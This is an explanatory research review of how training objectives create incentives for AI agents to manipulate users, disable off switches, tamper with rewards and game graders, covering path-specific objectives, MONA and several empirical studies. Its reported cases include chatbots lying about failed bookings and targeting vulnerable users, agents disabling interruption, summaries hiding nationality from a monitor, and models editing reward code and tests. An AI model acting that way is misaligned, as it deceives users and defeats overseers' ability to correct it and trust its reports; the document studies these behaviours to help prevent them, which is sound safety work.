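Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this redesign. They call part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for it and an agent could easily do harm by influencing it deliberately. Political beliefs are an example, since a company could hardly write down which beliefs its users ought to have. A *path-specific objective* rewards the agent only for effects that don't pass through the delicate variables. To calculate it, the designers choose a default action and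 estimate how the delicate variables, Z, would develop after it. They then score every other action as if Z had developed that way:

```
score of action a = E[U if the agent does a and Z develops as after the default action]
```

With the neutral post as the default, this gives 0.4 for the polarising post and 0.5 for the neutral one, as before. The default can come from a hypothetical policy that the designers trust, or from an assumption about how Z changes if left alone. The simplest choice is to freeze Z at its current value, as in the model of original opinions. Several proposals to stop agents tampering with their own rewards are also special cases.

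An agent trained this way still responds to the delicate variables but gets no credit for changing them. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and an ordinary agent pushes them into the river. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and freeze it, the agent takes the long route, unless the person ends up in the river for some other reason, in which case it takes the short one. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the open path, and it averaged 1.43 points.

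The method protects users only if the delicate variables are *stable*, meaning that an agent pursuing other goals is unlikely to damage them by accident. Farquhar and colleagues say that proving stability is an open problem, and that earlier proposals depended on stability without acknowledging it. Designers also have to draw the right graph, measure psychological states such as beliefs, and make an ethical judgement about which variables are delicate.

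Experiments also generally can't reveal path-specific effects beyond a single time step. For example, a user's loyalty to the site after the first post may affect later clicks both directly and through their later opinions. The objective should count only the direct effect, but an experiment on users would measure both together. Separating them takes extra assumptions, which designers can build into a simulation but can't easily check in real users.

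Armstrong and Gorman's own objection concerns variables that change together with the delicate one. Their example is a mobile game that matches new players with stronger opponents. A player who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive sword may think the sword is worth buying, even though a cheaper one is just as good. The designers could score the matching algorithm as if players' opinions of the swords had not changed. But players also learn about the game from a match, and the score still includes any effect of that knowledge on sales.

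The same thing can happen in the click example. Suppose a headline that inflames a user also makes them curious about how their friends reacted, which would raise their chance of clicking to 0.7 even if their opinions stayed calm. If the designers protect only opinions, the polarising post now scores 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55 and beats the neutral post, so the recommender inflames half its users even though it has no instrumental control incentive on their opinions.

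Replying to Armstrong and Gorman, the researchers behind the redesign agreed that an agent may influence a variable as a side effect, and said they had added "instrumental" to the incentive's name to make this clearer. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines a separate *impact incentive*, which covers an agent's influence on a variable whether it serves the agent's goal or is a side effect. Armstrong thought the problem was more serious than the reply suggested, because an agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the protected variable. The designers could also protect curiosity, and then each further variable they discovered. The commenter who mentioned pandas observes that each added protection also makes the agent worse at its job, and that after enough of them one might as well pick at random.

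### Recommenders trained in simulation

A diagram shows that an incentive is present, but a trained system may not act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a system does. It calls an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, and *hidden* if the system wouldn't learn that behaviour even with ample capacity and training. For example, a recommender that learns only from whether the latest user clicked may never learn to change who visits the site.

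They first built two very simple tests. In one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns it half a point more now but loses it a full point in the next round. They trained the agent to maximize only its reward in the current round, so they expected it to defect. With ordinary training it almost always did. They then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although the reward was the same. Each learner was still trained only on the current round's reward, but those that had been cooperating tended to score better at the time of selection, so the procedure copied them. Even without a population, a standard algorithm called Q-learning cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five, because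 it credited the current move with the benefit of the previous one.

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news site. Users become more interested in any topic the recommender puts at the top of their page, and they visit more or less often depending on how much that topic interests them. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using matching random seeds. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated the site.

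Greater accuracy could explain some of this, since an accurate recommender keeps showing people topics they already like, which strengthens those interests. The researchers therefore compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those with population-based training still caused more change above 60% accuracy but less below it, so only fairly good predictors seem to have exploited the incentive. All the recommenders had the same objective, so an analyst who knew only the objective and the site could not have distinguished those with population-based training from those without it.

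Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that if one learner changed its users, another would benefit. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the news site. Farquhar and colleagues later ran the same simulation 100 times and found that swapping slowed the drift in users' interests at first but increased it in the end, because it also made the recommenders more accurate. Their path-specific objectives reduced the drift with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. As intended, these objectives did not affect changes in users' loyalty, because the researchers had not treated loyalty as delicate.

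Some drift remained, and even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some, because users on this site are designed to grow more interested in whatever they see. Both experiments therefore show how training affects a recommender's use of a given power to influence people, but not how much of that power a real recommender has.

### Language models trained for approval

A chatbot trained on its users' ratings has a similar diagram, with a path from its reply through the user's beliefs or choices to the rating. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models this way in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. It held conversations with simulated users, played mostly by another copy of the same model, who rated its replies. They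 then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

In one setting, users ask the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that they can't see. Users tend to give poor ratings if the chatbot mentions the error. Their belief about the booking therefore lies on the path from the reply to the rating, and the diagram predicts an incentive to influence it. The trained model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, ignore the error, or suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In another setting, users ask for advice about a harmful act they are considering, such as trying a drug, and the simulation makes those who go ahead feel good about it. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

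Before this training the model had behaved almost entirely well, except in some of the advice conversations, so its past behaviour gave little warning of the harmful behaviour that appeared within a few rounds. Larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. The researchers had written the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, but it was not obvious that a safety-trained model would learn it so quickly, since the method explores only by sampling the model's own replies.

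The most worrying result involves a new observation as well as influence. The researchers set up conversations resembling therapy in which only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. The new observation was a short description of each user, which suggested either a gullible, dependent person or an independent one. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in the vulnerable 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

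A variant of the click example shows why averages can miss this. Suppose the polarising post always inflames 2% of users and never inflames the rest. A recommender that can't tell the two groups apart would get 0.408 clicks per user from the polarising post and 0.5 from the neutral one, so it shows everyone the neutral post. If it gains an input that identifies the 2%, it shows the polarising post to them alone and gets 0.506. The new input adds only 0.006 clicks per user, but the recommender goes from inflaming nobody to inflaming every susceptible user. Similarly, Williams and colleagues found that the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

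The researchers tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety data into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, the chatbot then stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead. In terms of the diagram, the filter ruled out some replies but left open the path through the user's beliefs.

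The diagram thus predicted which variables the model would try to influence, but not which tactic it would use. The model's stated reasons were a poor guide to its objective. When the researchers let a model trained with 10% vulnerable users reason privately before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Anyone who believed this reasoning would have made the user's welfare the utility node and predicted much better behaviour.

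These conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to show whether the models would learn slower forms of influence. The users were also simulated, though Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead real people about whether the models' answers were correct. They add that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. One of these platforms was Chai Research's app, and the company had published a paper on training its chatbots for engagement. Williams and colleagues think this training could have caused the behaviour, but nobody has compared the same chatbot with and without it.

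## Reinforcement learners with an off switch

Krueger and colleagues' recommenders all had the same objective but changed their users to different degrees because they were trained differently. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) describes a simpler case, in which one term in the learning rule determines whether an agent disables its off switch.

A robot has to cross a grid to reach a goal. The direct route crosses a tile where a supervisor freezes the robot in half of all episodes. A button off to one side disables the off switch. In the version that *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes, the direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42 points if nobody interrupts, and the detour via the button takes 12 steps and scores 38. These figures are consistent with a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and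 a penalty of 1 per step. If a frozen robot keeps losing a point per step until the episode ends at step 100, the direct route averages (42 − 100)/2 = −29.

A diagram of this grid with the reward as its utility node therefore predicts that the robot will press the button. Some standard learning algorithms do learn to press it, but others, given the same grid and reward, learn to walk past it. The prediction fails for these others because the diagram shows the causal links in the world, and what the algorithms optimise leaves out one of those links.

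### Actions that someone else can change

The usual model of reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some state and uses its policy to choose an action. The state and the action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. A discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for slightly less.

Langlois and Everitt define a *modified-action Markov decision process* by adding a function P_A(a | π, s) to an ordinary Markov decision process. The function gives the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary process, this equals the probability that the policy picks a. On the freezing tile, half the probability goes to the supervisor's choice, whatever the policy picks. The same function can describe a worn motor, a filter that blocks dangerous moves, or the errors introduced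 when a developer compresses a network to fit smaller hardware. Because it takes the whole policy as input, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the network before letting it act.

In the diagram, the decision node is the policy, since the agent doesn't fully control its actions.

```
modification → policy → action → next state → next action → next reward
modification → action
modification → next action
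policy → next action
```

*Discovering Agents* (2022) draws the problem differently, with the agent's choice as the decision and the possibly overridden action as a separate chance node. Langlois and Everitt draw an arrow from the modification to the policy because the agent is interrupted during training and can learn from the interruptions. The off switch is therefore a pre-policy change, and an optimal agent would adapt to it.

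It could do so in two ways. An agent has an *adversarial state incentive* if it gains by steering towards states where the modification matters less, such as those where the off switch no longer works. It has an *adversarial policy incentive* if it gains by choosing a policy that the modification affects less at the current step, for example one that avoids triggering a constraint. Both incentives require two directed paths from the modification to the same reward, one through the policy and one that bypasses it. The diagram allows a policy incentive if the paths can meet before the one through the policy reaches a state, and a state incentive if they can meet at a state or later. The diagram above allows both incentives.

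### Four objectives that usually agree

The most direct objective is *reward maximisation*, finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. Evolution strategies do this by trying many slightly different policies and moving towards the ones that scored best. Only the total matters, so every causal path to it counts, including the modification's effects on current and later actions.

Most reinforcement learning is less direct. The simplest algorithms keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows if action a happens in state s. Each estimate is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. The algorithms differ in which next action, a′, they use to calculate that value.

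```
Bellman optimality:      Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]
virtual policy value:    Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from π
empirical policy value:  Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from P_A
```

*Bellman optimality* is the objective of Q-learning. It uses the best next action, as if that action were sure to happen. P_A doesn't appear in the equation, so the solution is the best policy for a world without modification. The other two objectives belong to two versions of the Sarsa algorithm. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, so P_A is again absent and the solution is the same as for Q-learning.

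Empirical Sarsa uses the next action actually taken, so it accounts for the modification's effect on later steps. It ignores the effect on the current step because the agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a), which is the value of a being taken rather than of the policy choosing a. For some modifications, no policy satisfies Empirical Sarsa's objective.

Without modifications, all four objectives lead to the same optimal policies, but not when the supervisor intervenes at the freezing tile. After an intervention there, Q-learning lowers its estimate for the move that the supervisor forced, not for the move that the robot had chosen. Its estimate for walking on therefore comes only from episodes in which the robot did walk on, and Q-learning passes this estimate back to earlier tiles. At the start, ignoring the discount, it estimates the direct route at 42 and the detour at 38. Empirical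 Sarsa passes back a mixture of the two outcomes, so it estimates the direct route at about −29.

*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues) describes these differences as causal assumptions that come with each algorithm, and represents them in separate diagrams. The diagram for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa has no arrows from the modification to the actions. This means the modification can affect the reward only through the policy, so neither adversarial incentive can arise.

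### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested this in two environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test problems. One is the grid with the off switch. In the other, Whisky-Gold, reaching a gold coin earns 50 points, and a flask of whisky on the direct route earns 5. After drinking the whisky, the agent moves at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. Langlois and Everitt shrank this grid to four tiles by two to speed up learning. They also biased the random moves away from the gold, because random moves do little harm in such a small grid.

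They report 15 training runs per algorithm and 10⁸ steps of training, though their appendix gives 10 runs of 10⁷ steps.

| Algorithm | Counts modification of the current action | Counts modification of later actions | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | no | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | no | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | no | yes | yes | no |
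| evolution strategies | yes | yes | yes | no |

The behaviour of the final policies matched the theory. The result was least clear for Virtual Sarsa in the off-switch grid, where the average probability of disabling the switch rose near the end of training. Individual runs fluctuated between the two strategies, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to their fixed learning rate.

No algorithm did what its designers would want in both grids, because the supervisor's interruption and the whisky both change the agent's later actions. An algorithm that takes such changes into account avoids both the whisky and the interruption. One that ignores them leaves the off switch alone, but it treats the whisky as 5 extra points on the shortest route, as if the agent would still walk straight to the gold afterwards.

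A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing what to record as the action. If the training log for Whisky-Gold records the move the agent chose instead of the random move it made, the randomness becomes part of how the world responds to the agent's choices, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the modification to the agent's move depends only on the current state and what the policy picks there. By the same reasoning, logging the robot's chosen moves in the off-switch grid would teach Q-learning to press the button. An engineer could do this without changing the environment, the reward or the learning rule.

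Q-learning's good behaviour here also comes from indifference to the off switch. The robot ignores the button because the detour adds four steps. If the button lay on the shortest route, the robot would press it in passing.

Virtual Sarsa behaves like Q-learning even though Virtual Sarsa is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, and Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning that it learns the value of the best policy whatever it is doing now. This corrects *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which had attributed the difference between algorithms to that distinction. In another experiment, a supervisor used an imperfect simulation to check the agent. Only evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which the supervisor would not have wanted. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa scored worst but made the flaw in the reward obvious.

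### Training one step at a time

Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers could use such blind spots deliberately to make agents easier to control. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) does this on a larger scale. Its method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains an agent to ignore every reward after the current step. To keep the agent useful on long tasks, an overseer adds a score for how much each action seems likely to help later.

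```
ordinary training: choose a to maximise  reward now + expected later rewards
MONA:              choose a to maximise  reward now + overseer's approval of a
```

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, using at least two steps that work only in combination. In ordinary training, a path runs from each action through every later state to the later rewards, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on all of those states. Under MONA, later rewards are not utility nodes for the current action, so the incentive covers only the action's immediate result, the immediate reward, and the overseer's approval. A robot trained this way would head for the off-switch button only if the overseer approved of going there.

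The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about an action, and MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues regard the recommender scored on users' original opinions as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment.

The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how thorough they were. After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way typically wrote the same trivial test ten times, then wrote code that passed it but was otherwise wrong. The model trained with MONA got a lower reward but did much better on a separate set of good tests. Both methods used the same rewards, and the researchers ran each with ten random seeds.

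In the second setting, the same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA reached roughly that level. Ordinary training exceeded it by producing summaries that conveyed nationality indirectly, which almost never triggered the monitor. Changing only the nationality on each application sharply lowered the ordinary model's score but not the MONA model's.

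The third setting was a grid in which the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but every box earns a point, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the MONA team's released data. With ordinary training, the agent exploited the camera 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training removed that behavior. So MONA changes what training reinforces and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the trick.

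### What the overseer has to supply

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. A variant of the loan experiment based approval on outcomes. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the score of that decision became the summary's approval. The trained model soon learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to use nationality. In the diagram, this approval restores a path from the summary through a later decision to the utility. An overseer who waited for the final outcome and used it as the approval would recreate ordinary training.

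Approval that ignores outcomes can be only as good as the overseer's foresight. In theory, MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the value that an optimal policy would get from each resulting state. If the approval equals the value that a human expert would get, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, so MONA can improve on imitation. But an overseer would probably have given a low rating to AlphaGo's famous move in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which top players at first thought was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary training almost by definition. In January 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and fix reward hacking in them.

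Heath replaced the ideal approval in the camera grid with approval from simple trained classifiers. The best version never exploited the camera but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single seed. An agent that has barely learned to push boxes has had little chance to learn to exploit the camera, so the lack of exploitation is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

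Developers can also choose a middle course by letting the agent optimise over several steps. In the camera grid, a longer horizon helped the agent finish the task when the approval was noisy, but also made it more likely to exploit the camera. The effects of a longer horizon aren't always so regular. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. For similar reasons, they cannot prove that MONA rules out multi-step hacks. An agent may take the first step of a hack because that step looks good on its own, and then be able to take the next.

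### From tables to neural networks

Langlois and Everitt's convergence proofs are for agents that keep a separate estimate for every state and action. The agent must also try every action in every state repeatedly, which an off switch can prevent because a frozen robot can't try other actions. Large neural networks don't meet these conditions, and small changes to an algorithm can move it from one row of the table to another. *AI Safety Gridworlds* trained Rainbow, a deep-network relative of Q-learning. Rainbow normally calculates each estimate from several steps of real reward, but the researchers cut this to one step because with three the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. With the extra steps, the estimate included some of the effects of the agent's drunken moves.

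Developers usually train language models with *policy-gradient* methods, which belong to none of the four rows. The oldest, REINFORCE, makes each action more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Langlois and Everitt tested it only on a one-step problem with three actions, worth 1, 0 and −1. In this problem, the modification favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. Evolution strategies exploited this and averaged 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best-looking action and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the two best-looking actions and averaged −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour for later work.

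REINFORCE's behaviour seems easier to guess in the off-switch grid. The reward that follows a step towards the freezing tile includes the loss from being frozen, so REINFORCE should learn to press the button. If so, the reassuring results for Q-learning don't carry over to the methods that train language models.

MONA carries over more directly because it changes the training data. The researchers cut each recorded episode into one-step episodes, add the approval and then apply an ordinary policy-gradient update. Two of their three settings used a language model trained this way. Even so, removing an incentive from training doesn't guarantee that the trained network will be short-sighted. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained only to predict the next token can still write coherent paragraphs.

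A language model also has habits from earlier training. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave several models text versions of the gridworlds without explaining the goals or the rewards. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored close to the maximum in Whisky-Gold and on the hidden safety measure in the off-switch grid, a combination that none of Langlois and Everitt's algorithms achieved. But its reasoning showed that it had walked into the interruption tile on purpose, mistaking it for an item to collect. Anyone who inferred from its score that it accepted interruption would have been wrong about its world model.

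Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the other gridworlds. Training raised the models' visible reward but not their hidden safety scores. The models were competent enough at the start to settle on a rewarding strategy before they found the safe one.

The loan experiment also suggests that a trained model may not act optimally. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it *rewarded* mentions of nationality. An optimal agent would have mentioned nationality openly to get the extra reward, but the model still conveyed it indirectly, probably because it was already disinclined to mention it openly.

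*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the influence of starting habits into a formula. It concerns GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same task. In each batch of training, a behaviour grows according to how common it already is and how much better than average it scores:

```
growth in log-weight = constant × share of attempts showing the behaviour × its average advantage
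```

The developers fitted the constant to a single run, and the formula then predicted gains in reward across 318 other runs better than the starting frequencies alone did. If two behaviours have the same advantage, but a model shows one in half its attempts and the other in one attempt per thousand, the common one at first grows 500 times as fast. A model that almost never approaches the off-switch button could therefore finish training without learning to press it, even though the diagram contains the incentive. A model that already presses the button occasionally could quickly learn to do so regularly.

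## Agents that can change their own reward

The robot in the off-switch grid could disable a switch, but it couldn't change the rule that turned its moves into points. Other agents might be able to change how they are rewarded, because the program that calculates an agent's reward is often a file on a nearby computer, and the people who give the agent feedback are part of the world it acts on. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyzes what an agent would have reason to do if it could influence that program or those people. In *reward tampering*, an agent inappropriately influences the process that produces its reward. Exploiting a loophole in a badly written reward function doesn't count. The paper's only candidate among existing systems is the recommender that may stir up its users' emotions to get more likes.

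### Three routes to more reward

The paper's running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. Its designers want diamonds there and no rocks. At each step it receives:

```
reward = θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in goal area)
```

The intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the program starts with them reversed. A user stands on one tile and corrects both values if the agent visits that tile. Two other tiles each flip one of the values between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on them.

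```
action → next state → reward
action → next reward function → reward
intended reward function → next reward function
```

The designers want the agent to earn its reward through the state. But a directed path also runs through the reward function, so an agent that maximises its observed reward may have an instrumental control incentive on that function. Suppose the agent has time to deliver one rock and one diamond. Under the initial values, it does best by delivering only the rock, for 1 point per step. After a visit to the user, it would deliver only the diamond, again for 1 point. If it steps on the diamond tile instead, both values become +1 and it can deliver both objects for 2 points. An optimal agent steps on the tile, although the intended reward function would give the result 0.

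*Feedback tampering* follows the same path. Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so developers often train them on people's judgements, and an agent can then interfere with the judgements instead of the code. In the grid, the agent could avoid the correction by walking around the user. Everitt and colleagues also imagine an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer and learns to write its own. Whether an action counts as tampering depends on what the designers were relying on. In the grid, they relied on the agent passing the user and keeping off the two value tiles. Someone who saw only the moves and the points could not tell that walking around the user was tampering.

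An agent can also leave the reward function alone and corrupt its *input*.

```
action → next state → observation → reward
action → how states appear in observations → observation
```

In a second grid, the agent sees only four tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds it can see in the goal area. The agent can visit a certain tile to, in effect, tape a picture of a diamond to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. Similarly, a self-driving car with a faulty GPS receiver might find a way to appear to have arrived, and stop driving.

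An agent that steers with the same camera the reward function uses has some reason not to do this, because the pictures also keep it from seeing where it is going. If the engineers give the reward function a separate camera, the agent no longer has that reason.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

Isolating or encrypting the reward process might stop a weak agent from tampering with it, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences. They prefer designs that leave the agent with nothing to gain from tampering. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one of these, *current-reward-function optimisation*, in 2007 for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. At step k, the agent predicts the future states S_t and scores them all with its current reward function, Θ_k, even if that function will have changed by then.

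```
standard agent:                 maximise the sum over t of R(S_t; Θ_t)
current-reward-function agent:  maximise the sum over t of R(S_t; Θ_k)
```

In the grid, the agent no longer gains by setting both values to +1. Its current reward function gives 1 for the rock alone and 0 for the rock and diamond together, whatever a later function would give.

The agent's later decisions will still follow its later reward functions, so it may undo its own work. It might push rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then push the rocks out again to make room for diamonds. The remedy has two variants, which differ in whether the agent plans for such reversals.

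A *TI-considering* agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) does plan for them. Its diagram treats the decision at each step as belonging to a separate agent with its own reward function, and contains this path:

```
action 1 → reward function 2 → action 2 → state 3 → reward by function 1
```

The first agent can therefore gain by preserving the reward function, so that the second agent keeps pursuing the same goal. In the grid, it walks around the user, stays off the value tiles and delivers the rock. It has no incentive to inflate its reward, but it also avoids correction.

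A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it would always follow its current reward function. In its diagram, the next reward function does not affect any later action, so the agent has no reason to protect or change it. It sets off to collect rocks, passes the user on the way, and collects diamonds from then on.

| Agent | Values it ends up with | Delivers | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
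|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | both +1 | rock and diamond | 2 | 0 |
| TI-considering | the initial, wrong ones | rock | 1 | −1 |
| TI-ignoring | the user's correction | diamond | 1 | 1 |

This is the same division as in the off-switch grid, where Empirical Sarsa took interruptions into account and prevented them, while Q-learning ignored them. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some versions of Sarsa may be naturally TI-considering and Q-learning naturally TI-ignoring. Like Q-learning, the TI-ignoring agent behaves well only because it is indifferent. If the user stood out of its way, the agent would never go to get the correction, and it would step on a value tile that lay on its shortest route.

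Both predictions also assume that certain arrows are absent from the diagrams. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and it must score states of the world, not later versions of itself. The first condition fails if other people can read the agent's code, because the agent might then rewrite its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate. For the TI-considering agent, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might tamper with it to learn something from the user's reaction.

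A TI-considering agent protects its reward function from accidental changes, while a TI-ignoring agent lets people change it, so the choice between them depends on whether the designers worry more about accidents or about being unable to change the reward function themselves.

Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that anticipate corrections without trying to steer them. A *direct learning* agent treats the user's preferences as unknown and the feedback as evidence about them. In the grid, it goes to the user as early as possible. Its only remaining incentive to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. People usually want this, but a capable agent might do it by interrogating the user forcefully. The designers also have to specify how feedback relates to preferences, because the agent never observes the preferences and so can't learn the relation from data. A *counterfactual*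 agent avoids that difficulty. It optimises the reward function that the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed some harmless default policy, much as path-specific objectives score a recommender on the opinions its users would have had. However, it may disregard a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy.

For input tampering, the most practical proposal is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has taped pictures of diamonds to its own lens can still keep track of where the real diamonds are, so the pictures don't increase its reward. But the reward function then has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which is hard when the agent is a large neural network. And if further training changes how the network encodes its beliefs, the designer faces the same choice again between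 an agent that resists the change and one that ignores it.

### The premise that reward is the goal

The utility node in the tampering diagrams is the reward that the agent observes, because Everitt and colleagues define an "RL agent" as any agent that optimises a reward signal. They set aside the possibility that training produces a system with some other goal. The prediction of tampering depends on this choice of utility node. If training in the grid produced an agent that wanted diamonds in the goal area rather than a higher reward, it would gain nothing from flipping the value of rocks.

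Such an agent could still have an indirect reason to tamper with its reward, even though it doesn't value reward itself. If training continues, the reward it gets now will change its later policy, and so how many diamonds it collects. An agent that understood this might protect a reward function that favours diamonds, or try to score well under one that favours something else so that training doesn't change its goal. The diagram needs an extra arrow from reward to future policy to represent this incentive, and the agent has the incentive only if its world model includes that arrow too.

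Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that trained agents do not in general optimise reward. In most reinforcement learning, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network, strengthening whatever computation came before it. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the reward reinforces the computations that led to it, presumably something like recognising rubbish and carrying it to the bin. Training can reinforce plans to raise the reward counter only if the network already forms such plans and acts on them. On this view, the diagram for the cleaning robot should have tidy rooms or full bins as its utility node, and a robot that came across its own reward code would have no particular reason to change it.

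Turner's argument is weaker for an agent designed to predict the reward of each plan and pick the plan with the highest, as the current-reward-function agent does, because reward is then its goal by construction. Language models are a less clear case. Before reinforcement learning begins, they have been trained on a lot of text, some of it about reinforcement learning. They may therefore have the idea of pleasing a grader from the start, but whether they act on it has to be tested empirically.

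### How often models game their graders

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested language models for reward tampering in 2024. They trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, first by flattering users' political views and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 700, and in 7 of those it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never edited its reward code in 100,000 trials.

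Within a year, a model was found gaming its score without any such curriculum. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 had hacked its score in about 30% of runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of runs on a larger, more general set. METR thought the difference was partly because o3 could read the whole scoring function in the first set. Being able to read it amounts to a new observation. METR also asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, and it answered no each time.

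*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) is a joint study by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research. It examined *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at different stages of training, from a run that trained o3 for capability and included no safety training. The checkpoints searched for or read the grader in up to a third of samples in tests designed to bring out this behaviour. Two of them reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at it in 39–42%, so relying on the written reasoning would have missed some cases. The study also cites METR's 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same setup.

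A model's awareness of grading doesn't always appear in its written reasoning. A monitor of internal network activity found signs of it in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, in cases where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Anthropic also suppressed the internal representation of the grader in another model, Claude Fable 5, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Because this was an intervention, it is closer to evidence about goals than a count of reward hacks is.

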